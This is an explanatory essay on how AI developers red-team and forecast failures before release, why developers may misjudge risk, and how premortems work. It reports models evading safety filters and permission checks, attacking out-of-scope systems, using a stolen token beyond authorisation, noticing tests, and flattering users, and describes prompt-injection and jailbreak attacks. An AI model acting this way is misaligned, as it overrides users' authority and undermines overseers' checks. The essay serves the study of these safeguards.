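# Red-teaming and forecasting before an AI model is released

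## What red-teaming and forecasting before release involve

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers can address the weakness. A forecast is a prediction, stated with a probability or a rate before the outcome is known, so that others can score it afterwards. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), routinely red-team their models before release and have recently begun to forecast as well. They apply both practices to a candidate model, which is a finished or nearly finished model that they have not yet decided whether to release. Both practices are meant to counter optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate the likelihood of bad outcomes for one's own project.

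### From the end of training to release

Developers test a model while they are still training it, using saved copies called snapshots. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, the company evaluates several snapshots, then bases its final judgment of risk on the candidate model and the trend leading up to it. Some snapshots are "helpful-only", meaning they have no safeguards. Testers want such a version because a refusal hides whether the model knows the answer.

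The early tests mostly measure what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, developers' safety frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation, then safeguards, then an analysis of the remaining risk, often informed by red-teaming. For example, a company might test whether its model could help a novice make a weapon, add safeguards, and then have people attack the protected model to see what harmful help it still gives.

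Protections can be further training, filters that screen requests and answers, or limits on who gets access. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed certain biology, chemistry and hacking requests to a weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Protections also need testing. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI re-ran attacks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer worked and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

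Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house. It also engages external evaluators, people or organisations outside the developer that test a model or review its risk assessment, and considers their input in its launch decision. These evaluators may have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. Because the window was short and the model often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

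Testers do not always get the exact model that customers will use. Those who tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help with biological and chemical weapons generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic calls that snapshot representative, and it may well have been, but applying the results to the released model depends on that claim.

After testing, someone has to decide whether to release the model, and OpenAI does this internally. Its *Preparedness Framework* assigns a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders to make recommendations. The group can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decisions.

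Developers release a model with a system card, a document that reports their tests, the known risks and the safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is over 200 pages long, and the company also publishes a periodic risk report covering all its models. Cards can change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three days in its first month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test, and once to add that finding no failures in a test does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

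Much of this began as voluntary practice. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now require some transparency, and OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with those requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found no standardised external audits, and said it was too early to know in detail what the new rules will change.

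Monitoring starts before launch, when staff use the model themselves, and continues afterwards. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, more rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. All of this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring for misbehaviour on all outside use of Astra that involves tools. Monitoring also provides the outcomes needed to score forecasts.

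### A pharmacy assistant

To see how red-teaming differs from forecasting, suppose a pharmacy chain is about to launch an assistant that answers parents' questions about children's medicine.

A red-teamer, writing as a tired parent, gives a child's weight as "44" without a unit, meaning 44 pounds (about 20 kilograms). The assistant assumes kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. The chain now knows that this failure can happen, but not whether it will happen once a year or ten times a day.

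To forecast, the chain has its new assistant answer 100,000 questions that customers sent to the old one, and finds the mistake in three answers. If it expects two million questions a month, its best guess is 60 bad answers a month. Because three cases are few, a standard 95% interval is wide, from about 12 to 175 a month. A forecast can also cover the resulting harm, such as a 5% chance that the assistant's advice puts at least one child in hospital within a year. This also requires estimating how many parents would follow the advice without noticing the error, and how dangerous a double dose of that medicine is.

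Other kinds of checking would tell the chain other things:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The new assistant answers 970 of 1,000 dosing questions correctly, and the old one managed 940.
- A capability test measures what a system can do at its best, whether or not it normally would. Could the assistant work out which products on the shelves combine into a poison?
- An audit checks the company. If the chain claims that a pharmacist reviews every answer about infants, an auditor goes and looks at the records.

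*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. A red team can find many failures quickly without conducting an audit in this sense.

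Companies use these terms more loosely. Anthropic's "expert red-teaming" for biological and chemical weapons was largely a capability test, in which specialists worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. Such ratings can vary widely between experts. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

### Why each needs the other

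Red-teaming results and forecasts can each mislead when read alone, as two figures OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol show. In one test, OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted a tempting shortcut in a system outside the assigned task. With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, the model mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system 55.4% of the time. In the other exercise, the model redid the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' past work, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of them, or 0.135%. The two exercises counted somewhat different behaviour, but the gap mostly reflects the different situations. OpenAI chose the puzzles because they were likely to provoke cheating, so the 55.4% rate doesn't indicate how often an ordinary user would see it.

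A list of red-team findings needs to include how often each failure is likely to occur in ordinary use. Without these rates, a developer can't tell which failures will reach thousands of people and which took an expert, a couple of days and a lot of luck to produce. Fixes also have drawbacks, since a filter that blocks more harmful requests usually blocks more harmless ones.

Forecasting also depends on red-teaming, because estimates from ordinary use rarely detect rare failures. If a failure has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, a developer who samples one million has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses this example to argue that such forecasting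 complements red-teaming but cannot replace it. The company doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Red-teamers also help to list the failures that a counting exercise should look for. The pharmacy chain would probably not have searched its 100,000 answers for confusion between pounds and kilograms if nobody had thought of that mistake.

### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model

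Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse.

A model can misbehave even when the user has no bad intentions. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. The model extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service, though the user had not clearly authorised this. Brundage and colleagues likewise list intentional misuse and unintended system behaviour as separate categories of risk.

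Prompt injection falls between the two. An attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. The user is innocent and may well be the victim.

Past work gives a reasonable basis for estimating how often a model will misbehave in everyday work, but the rate of misuse depends on how many people try and how hard they try. An attacker who fails can try again, so testers often report success over many attempts. The security company Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of fifteen prompt injections would succeed in a given scenario at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once a working jailbreak is on the internet, people can deliberately trigger a failure that almost never came up in ordinary conversation.

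### Where the practices came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts to do much the same.

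Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming became narrower when it was applied to AI. In their view, it was a way of questioning a whole plan from its inception, including whether to build the thing at all, while AI companies mostly look for flaws in a model that already exists. This seems an accurate description of testing before release. But that testing can't begin until there is something to release, so its narrowness seems less a fault than a reason not to rely on it alone.

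Forecasting developed separately from red-teaming. Meteorologists needed a way to grade statements like "70% chance of rain", so in 1950 Glenn Brier proposed averaging the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected and scored political experts' predictions. In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services began running tournaments in which teams competed to predict world events.

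Both practices were in use for AI releases by March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* borrows a definition of red-teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and ended up with more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. They attacked early versions, OpenAI added protections, and the cycle repeated. Separate quantitative evaluations measured how likely the model was to produce forbidden content when prompted for it. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably shaped what they looked for. In a footnote, it also worried that the term "red team" could give false assurance and promised clearer terminology, but the old term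 remained in use. OpenAI also recruited expert forecasters to predict how the way it launched GPT-4 might affect the race between AI companies.

### Three questions that people run together

Are developers biased towards thinking their own systems safe? Do red-teaming and forecasting find real failures? Does anyone act on what they find?

People arguing about testing before release often move from one of these questions to another, though answering yes to one settles very little about the rest. A developer with a sober view of its own model can run weak tests, and one that badly underestimates the danger can hire an excellent red team, receive an alarming list of failures, and release on the planned date anyway. Bias concerns what developers believe about the risks, but it is easily confused with their incentives to investigate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an argument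 that developers' incentives do not favour thorough risk assessment, which could be true even of people who see the risks quite accurately but have commercial reasons to look no further.

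## Why developers may underestimate the risks of their own systems

The idea that developers underestimate the dangers of their own models comes from psychology experiments, mostly on students. Those experiments concern illness, late essays and lottery tickets, so anyone who applies them to an AI company has to argue that people there make the same mistakes about a new model. Psychologists still disagree about whether the most famous experiment measured optimism.

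### Expecting misfortune to strike other people

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students how likely they were, compared with their classmates, to experience 42 events. On average, the students rated their chances as above average for good events, such as owning a home, and below average for bad ones. Any one student may be right to expect a below-average risk of illness, but the students as a group can't be, so Weinstein concluded that the group was too optimistic.

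His second study suggested a reason. Students listed the factors they thought affected their own chances of eight events. A second group read these lists and became less optimistic about the same events, though some of their optimism remained. People apparently think of what protects them and forget that others have much the same protection. The same could happen at an AI company, whose staff know their own filters, tests and careful colleagues in detail but know their rivals' mostly from the news.

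The pattern also appears in large samples. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* surveyed about 8,700 people on Covid-19. The average answer was 0.8 standard deviations on the optimistic side of neutral for catching the disease, but only 0.35 for becoming severely ill. Respondents thought they had far more control over infection than over severity, which explained part of the difference.

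### Whether the optimism is a statistical artefact

Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that people with no bias can produce the same answers as Weinstein's students. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain how in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, using lung cancer as an example.

About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. Suppose everyone knew whether they would get it and rated their risk on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% would correctly circle +3, and the other 94% would correctly circle something below zero, perhaps only −1. The average would be 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, which a researcher would report as optimism even though nobody had made a mistake. For the answers to average zero, the future patients would have to circle a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops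 at 3.

Small samples make the problem slightly worse. A random sample of 100 people has about a 44% chance of containing fewer than six future patients and a 39% chance of containing more than six, so studies tend to include too few of the people whose answers would raise the average.

The third effect can occur even if nobody knows the future, because people tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Suppose they believe that 12% of people get the disease, when only 6% do. They all take a test that comes back positive for 80% of future patients and 20% of everyone else. Someone who starts from 12% and applies probability theory correctly will estimate their own risk at about 35% after a positive result and 3% after a negative one. Because the disease is rarer than they think, 24% of them test positive instead of the 27% they would expect. Their estimates of their own risk therefore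 average 10.8%. This looks like optimism because it is lower than the 12% they give for the average person, but it is much higher than the true average of 6%.

Harris and colleagues looked for any optimism left over after these effects. They gave 102 female students a list of 40 events, based on Weinstein's but with more good events that are rare, such as marrying a millionaire. Real optimists should overrate their chances of good events, whereas the artefact should make people appear to underrate their chances of any rare event. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students' average answer for bad events was −0.32, the apparent optimism Weinstein had found. For good events it was −0.46, which indicates pessimism. Perceived frequency explained 58% of the variation between events, while desirability explained none by itself. Four more studies found no sign of optimism, and in two of them people overestimated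 the chances of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)*, found a similar pattern and explained it by suggesting that when people compare themselves with the average person, they focus on their own chances and hardly consider the other person's. They therefore think they are less likely than average to suffer rare misfortunes and more likely to suffer common ones. On this account, people are mistaken, but not because of wishful thinking.

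Tali Sharot and colleagues tried another method in 2011. They asked people to estimate their own chance of various misfortunes, told them the average person's risk, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was good than when it was bad. Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that simulated people without any bias can produce this lopsided pattern, and found no optimism in their own experiments, which covered good events as well as bad ones. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that Shah's experiments had confounds, and that the optimism reappeared once they corrected for these. In 2022, the critics tested events that people regarded as neither good nor bad and found the same lopsided updating, which makes optimism a poor explanation for it.

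The critics of Weinstein's scale seem to be right about its method, and the Covid survey may have the same weakness. The scale gives misleading results for rare, bad events, which include disasters caused by an AI model. Suppose that each of five companies says its model is less dangerous than the average. If four of the models carry a 1% risk of some disaster and the fifth carries 11%, the average is 3% and four of the companies are right. To show that developers are too optimistic, someone has to compare their estimates with what happens.

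### Late theses and the inside view

Researchers can underestimate how long their own work will take. The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The average best guess was 33.9 days. The 33 students who finished during the study took 55.5 days on average, and the other four still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

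Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, even though their predictions were too short on average. A developer could likewise know which of its model's risks are the largest and still underestimate all of them.

Buehler and colleagues had another 78 students talk aloud as they estimated when they would finish an assignment. Of the thoughts they voiced, 71% were plans for doing the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and only 7% were about how earlier assignments had gone. When the researchers asked about past delays, students tended to blame passing circumstances that had little to do with the next task. Someone who believes a past delay was a fluke has no reason to allow for another. People judging someone else's project made more use of past experience and overestimated how long the other person would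 take.

*Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, lists studies that found it in personal, academic and work tasks. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described how it affected a team Kahneman was on, which was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Everyone on the team estimated that the job would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in under seven years. He already knew this when he made his own estimate, which was as hopeful as the others'. The team finished eight years later.

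Kahneman and Lovallo called the team's method the "inside view" because it starts from the details of the plan. The expert's answer was based on the "outside view", which starts from how similar cases turned out. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article for project managers, describes how Bent Flyvbjerg and others have since applied the outside view to large samples of projects by comparing predicted and actual costs.

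In an AI company, the inside view might be that the staff tested the model for dangerous chemistry, found some, and added a filter, so the model is safe to release. Someone taking the outside view would first ask how many earlier filters were still effective after a month of public use. Past releases can answer that question for jailbreaks, so the outside view corrects optimism about familiar failures. It can encourage optimism about unprecedented ones, because a risk analyst who looked only at past models would find that none had caused the end of civilisation and would be more reassured than the evidence warrants.

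### Control, commitment and familiarity

Three other findings concern how people feel about something they have chosen, paid for or spent a lot of time with.

The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate how much one's actions affect an outcome. Ellen Langer demonstrated it in 1975 by selling one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Some picked their own ticket, while others took the one the seller gave them. Before the draw, she asked how much they would want for their tickets. Those who had picked their own wanted $8.67 on average and the rest wanted $1.96, although picking a ticket doesn't change its chance of winning.

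Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because one has already invested a lot in it. Barry Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some students chose which part would get an initial $10 million, while others inherited a predecessor's choice. All of them then learned how the chosen part had performed and divided another $20 million. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that part about $13 million of the new money on average. Every other group, including students who had inherited a bad choice, gave less than $10 million on average.

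People also come to like what they see often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Robert Zajonc (1968) showed people made-up foreign words up to 25 times each and asked them to guess whether the words meant something good or bad. People guessed more favourable meanings for words they had seen more often. A later review of 208 experiments found the effect robust.

### Applying the findings to AI developers

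The AI researcher Andrew Critch listed such biases in 2018 for a long paper on existential risk from AI. Many famous results in psychology had recently failed to replicate, so he chose ones that had held up. He cut the passage when a prospective co-author worried that AI academics would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science, and published it years later.

Critch is mainly concerned with an extreme case, an AI system so powerful that people can't stop it once they have deployed it. There is no mature science for telling whether such a system is safe, so its developers would have to interpret their experiments by intuition, which Critch expects the biases to distort. A team under an illusion of control may not notice that it has built something uncontrollable. If the team does notice that the system is powerful and hard to make safe, it may press on with the same design because of the years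 already spent. Critch cites research that found software teams especially prone to this. Months of daily contact may also make the staff fond of the model and inclined to trust it. Finally, developers may underestimate the risk of a catastrophe because it would kill them too, just as people underestimate their own risk of cancer or a car crash.

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) covers many more biases and applies them to everyday decisions. For example, a team that has to launch before a competitor may misjudge how long its safety work will take and run out of time for the most important part. People are also overconfident about numbers. In one experiment, they gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but only 68% of the ranges did. Roy-Stang and Davies think an analyst at an AI company would make the same mistake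 and plan for too narrow a set of outcomes. Developers may also avoid looking at signs that their project is less safe than they expected, as people avoid other unwelcome feedback.

Roy-Stang and Davies make more cautious claims about optimism than Critch does. They say people can be optimistic and pessimistic at once, that individuals differ a lot, and that it may not be possible to draw general conclusions.

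Both accounts are plausible, but they are arguments by analogy. Neither Critch nor Roy-Stang and Davies tested their claims on AI developers. Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments, including one in which people would play a game alongside an AI that follows their instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and then rate how much control they had. They note that an AI that only pretended to obey would defeat the test.

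Biases can also be used to explain too much. Psychologists have described more than 200, and many of them make people too fearful. Roy-Stang and Davies themselves say that people who constantly hear predictions of doom may come to think AI more dangerous than it is. This could easily happen at a company that employs many people to think about catastrophic risks. With so many biases to choose from, one can explain why a developer was too relaxed and, if that turns out to be wrong, why it was too nervous.

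### Programmers who expected AI to speed them up

A trial of experienced programmers comes closer to the AI industry. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers recruited through METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models. They completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

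Before each task, a programmer predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result, offering most of them up to $50 for accurate predictions and the rest up to $100.

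| Who predicted or measured | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| The 16 programmers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The 16 programmers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The programmers were wrong about AI even after using it for many hours. Like the thesis students, they knew a good deal about their work. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without. Becker and colleagues think the programmers' optimism probably contributed to the slowdown, presumably because people who expect a tool to help keep using it. They also warn against generalising, because these programmers knew their projects unusually well and the projects were large and demanding. AI might have saved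 time for someone writing a small program from scratch.

AI tools have since improved considerably. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026 than in the first trial, but it couldn't determine by how much.

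So the optimism of 2025 may only have been premature, but people's reports of their own gains are still hard to trust. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on how METR phrased the question, and their speed by 3. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, knowing about a past error can make people more careful, although METR says its staff might be overcorrecting or doing different work.

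These studies measured optimism about a benefit, not a danger. The programmers had not built the models they were using, although the machine-learning experts included people from leading AI companies. It is also unclear whether this optimism would lead people to overestimate or underestimate risk. Someone who overrates a model's abilities may overestimate how much it could help a terrorist, while someone who overrates its reliability will expect too few accidents.

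### Seeing the risk and releasing anyway

A developer may also release a dangerous model even though it has judged the danger correctly, perhaps because a rival is about to launch or investors are waiting. It may accept the risk openly, or give the public a lower estimate than the one it believes. A company that honestly underestimates a risk can learn from a red team, but a company that already knows about the risk needs a reason to act on it.

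Flyvbjerg calls deliberate underestimation "strategic misrepresentation." In 2002, he and his colleagues compared the forecast and final costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than forecast. Across all the projects, final costs averaged 28% above the forecasts, which had not become more accurate in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that honest forecasters would have learned from so many overruns, so the planners must have been understating costs to get their projects approved.

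That inference is weaker than it looks. The thesis students had finished work late before but didn't learn from it, because they explained it away. Buehler and colleagues accept that promoters of big projects may be optimistic on purpose, but they also tested whether people are optimistic when they aren't promoting anything. They asked 104 students when they would finish various tasks, and told some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. On average, students felt 74% sure of finishing their academic tasks on time, but finished only 37% of them on time. The experts in METR's first trial were also far too optimistic, even though they were offered money for accuracy. These results show that sincere optimism exists, but not how much of it there is in an AI company with billions of dollars at stake.

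Some public evidence suggests that AI developers recognise the dangers of AI, but it doesn't show whether they judge their own systems accurately. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could sign that and still believe that the danger lies in other companies' models. Individual releases are just as hard to interpret. When OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 although some testers had said it felt off, the company may have misjudged the problem, or recognised it and considered it acceptable.

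Private predictions would help to distinguish these explanations. Before a release, a researcher could ask a developer's staff how likely particular failures are, keep the answers confidential, pay for accuracy, and later compare the answers with the company's public claims and with what happened. If the staff are biased, their private estimates will be too low. If the company is misrepresenting the risk, the private estimates will be about right and the public ones lower. If the company released the model knowing the risk, both may be about right. The comparison requires actual outcomes rather than outsiders' opinions, because outsiders may be too pessimistic, as Buehler's observers were about other people's deadlines.

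Catastrophes are too rare for scoring predictions, so the staff would also have to predict many smaller failures, such as whether someone will publish a working jailbreak within a week. Suppose they gave each of 100 unrelated failures a 1% chance, and five of them happened. If the estimates were accurate, five or more failures would happen in only about one in 300 such sets of predictions, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation.

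The researcher would also need to include models that developers decided not to release. For example, five companies might be considering similar models, each with a true risk of 5%, and honestly estimate the risk at 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%. Their estimates are right on average, but if each company releases its model only when its estimate is 3% or below, the only model released will be from the company that underestimated the risk most. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Anyone who studied only released models would wrongly conclude that developers tend to underestimate risk, even though the five companies' errors were random.

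Bias and incentives may be hard to distinguish, even in a careful study, because incentives can produce bias. Roy-Stang and Davies cite evidence that stress and competition strengthen the illusion of control. A race between companies could therefore make their staff sincerely more confident, lowering their private risk estimates as well as their public ones. A researcher could look for this effect by asking the same people for estimates repeatedly and checking whether they drop when a rival announces a launch date but nothing about their own model has changed.

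Critch, Roy-Stang and Davies did not compare AI developers' estimates of danger with later outcomes, and METR measured time and productivity instead. METR wants to repeat its survey inside major AI companies. With little extra work, it could add a few questions about what might go wrong with the next model and keep the answers to compare with what happens after its release.

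## Methods for making a team argue against its own plan

Psychologists and managers have devised several ways to make people question their own plans, and an AI developer could use any of them in the weeks before a release. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the plan. Reference class forecasting bases an estimate on how similar past projects turned out.

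Arguing against its own plan could help a team list more ways the plan might fail, make the team less confident, or lead it to a better decision. Researchers have mostly studied the first two effects, because they can count reasons and collect confidence ratings within an hour. There is fairly good evidence that premortems lower confidence, mixed evidence on whether they produce longer lists, and little evidence on whether they improve decisions.

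### A premortem for an email agent

The usual procedure comes from *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), by the psychologist Gary Klein. Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that can read, sort and send its customers' email, and eight of the people who built it meet to review the plan.

1. The project manager explains the plan, including what the agent may do without asking and when it will launch.
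2. The leader announces that it is now six months later and the launch was a disaster.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one new reason, and they keep going round until someone has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

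A security engineer might write that criminals sent customers emails containing hidden instructions, which the agent followed, forwarding password-reset links. Someone from customer support might write that the agent asked for approval so often that people stopped reading what they approved. A junior tester might write that management set the launch date before testing began, so nobody wanted to report a problem that would take a month to fix. A red team can check the first reason by attacking the agent, and the company can check the second in a trial with customers, but no test of the agent would reveal the third.

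Pretending that the project has failed makes criticism safer, because the leader has already declared the failure and is only asking why it happened. Klein describes a session about software for military air-campaign planners. One team member, who had been silent throughout a long earlier meeting, said the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

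Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who ran premortems on US national security plans, warn that the results may leak to the press or Congress and that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan. They therefore worked with a trusted group and kept no written record. An AI company might also want to avoid written records for fear of lawsuits, but it couldn't then check later whether its staff had foreseen a failure.

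### Longer lists and the 30% claim

Klein supports the premortem with an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989). He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." Other management writers often repeat the figure.

The word "correctly" is a mistake. Collins explains in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that people in the experiment gave about 30% more reasons, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess how good those reasons were. If a team lists 13 possible causes of failure instead of 10, the extra three may include the one that matters, or they may all be far-fetched.

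Mitchell and colleagues varied whether an event was in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or merely possible. Certainty made more difference than timing. People wrote longer explanations, with more specific episodes, when they were told the event was certain. A leader might therefore get much the same list of reasons by simply saying "This launch will fail. Why?", without asking the team to imagine the future.

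Later comparisons had mixed results. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a premortem gave about as many reasons as those who imagined the worst case. When 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

Better evidence on quality comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used.

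The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the rare, potentially catastrophic problems that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. An AI developer would most like to reproduce this improvement in spotting rare problems. But the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, so a few unusually good teams could have affected the comparison.

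Even a good list can mislead people who treat it as complete. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which hospitality managers saw a diagram of things that could go wrong at a restaurant. They estimated that causes missing from the diagram accounted for 7% of the chance of trouble, but the true figure was 54%. Warning people about this error doesn't seem to help, but asking them to add causes does. When the diagram showed six causes instead of twelve, the error fell by half if managers added two of their own and disappeared if they added six. An AI team would therefore do better to write its own list of risks before reading the one in the previous model's system card.

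### Lower confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five procedures. Imagining that the plan had failed, known as a premortem, reduced confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Klein was testing a method he had promoted, but other results point the same way. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for getting people to change their passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference.

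Lower confidence is an improvement only if the original confidence was too high. Nobody carried out the flu plan or the password plan, so the students' ratings couldn't be compared with an outcome. It is also unclear why confidence recovered in the flu experiment. The students may have fixed real weaknesses, or they may have felt better simply because they had written something down.

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. In an experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review, managers at a large company judged whether its short-term debts would be above or below a certain sum, and said how sure they were. Half of them then had to give the main reason they might be wrong, after which they could change their answer.

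| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterargument | 72% | 54% | 18 points |
| One counterargument | 73% | 62% | 11 points |

The counterargument made the managers more accurate but no less confident, so measuring only their confidence would have missed the improvement.

The effect is not entirely reliable. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues report that when Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people for reasons for and against their answers, overconfidence fell in the first experiment but not in the second. Reasons against an answer affected confidence more than reasons for it. Newby-Clark and colleagues also asked people to describe how their own tasks might go badly before predicting when they would finish. This did not make the predictions less optimistic, because people found their own pessimistic stories implausible. They took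 such stories more seriously when predicting when someone else would finish, which is a reason to show a premortem's list to people outside the project.

Repeated feedback can also make people's confidence more accurate. Shell's newly hired geologists used to give some sites a 40% chance of containing oil, but only one or two in ten of those wells produced any. The company trained them on past cases, asking for numerical predictions before revealing the outcomes. After that, about four in ten of their 40% predictions came true, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. An AI company could train staff on its earlier releases in the same way, if it had recorded enough predictions and outcomes.

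### Better decisions

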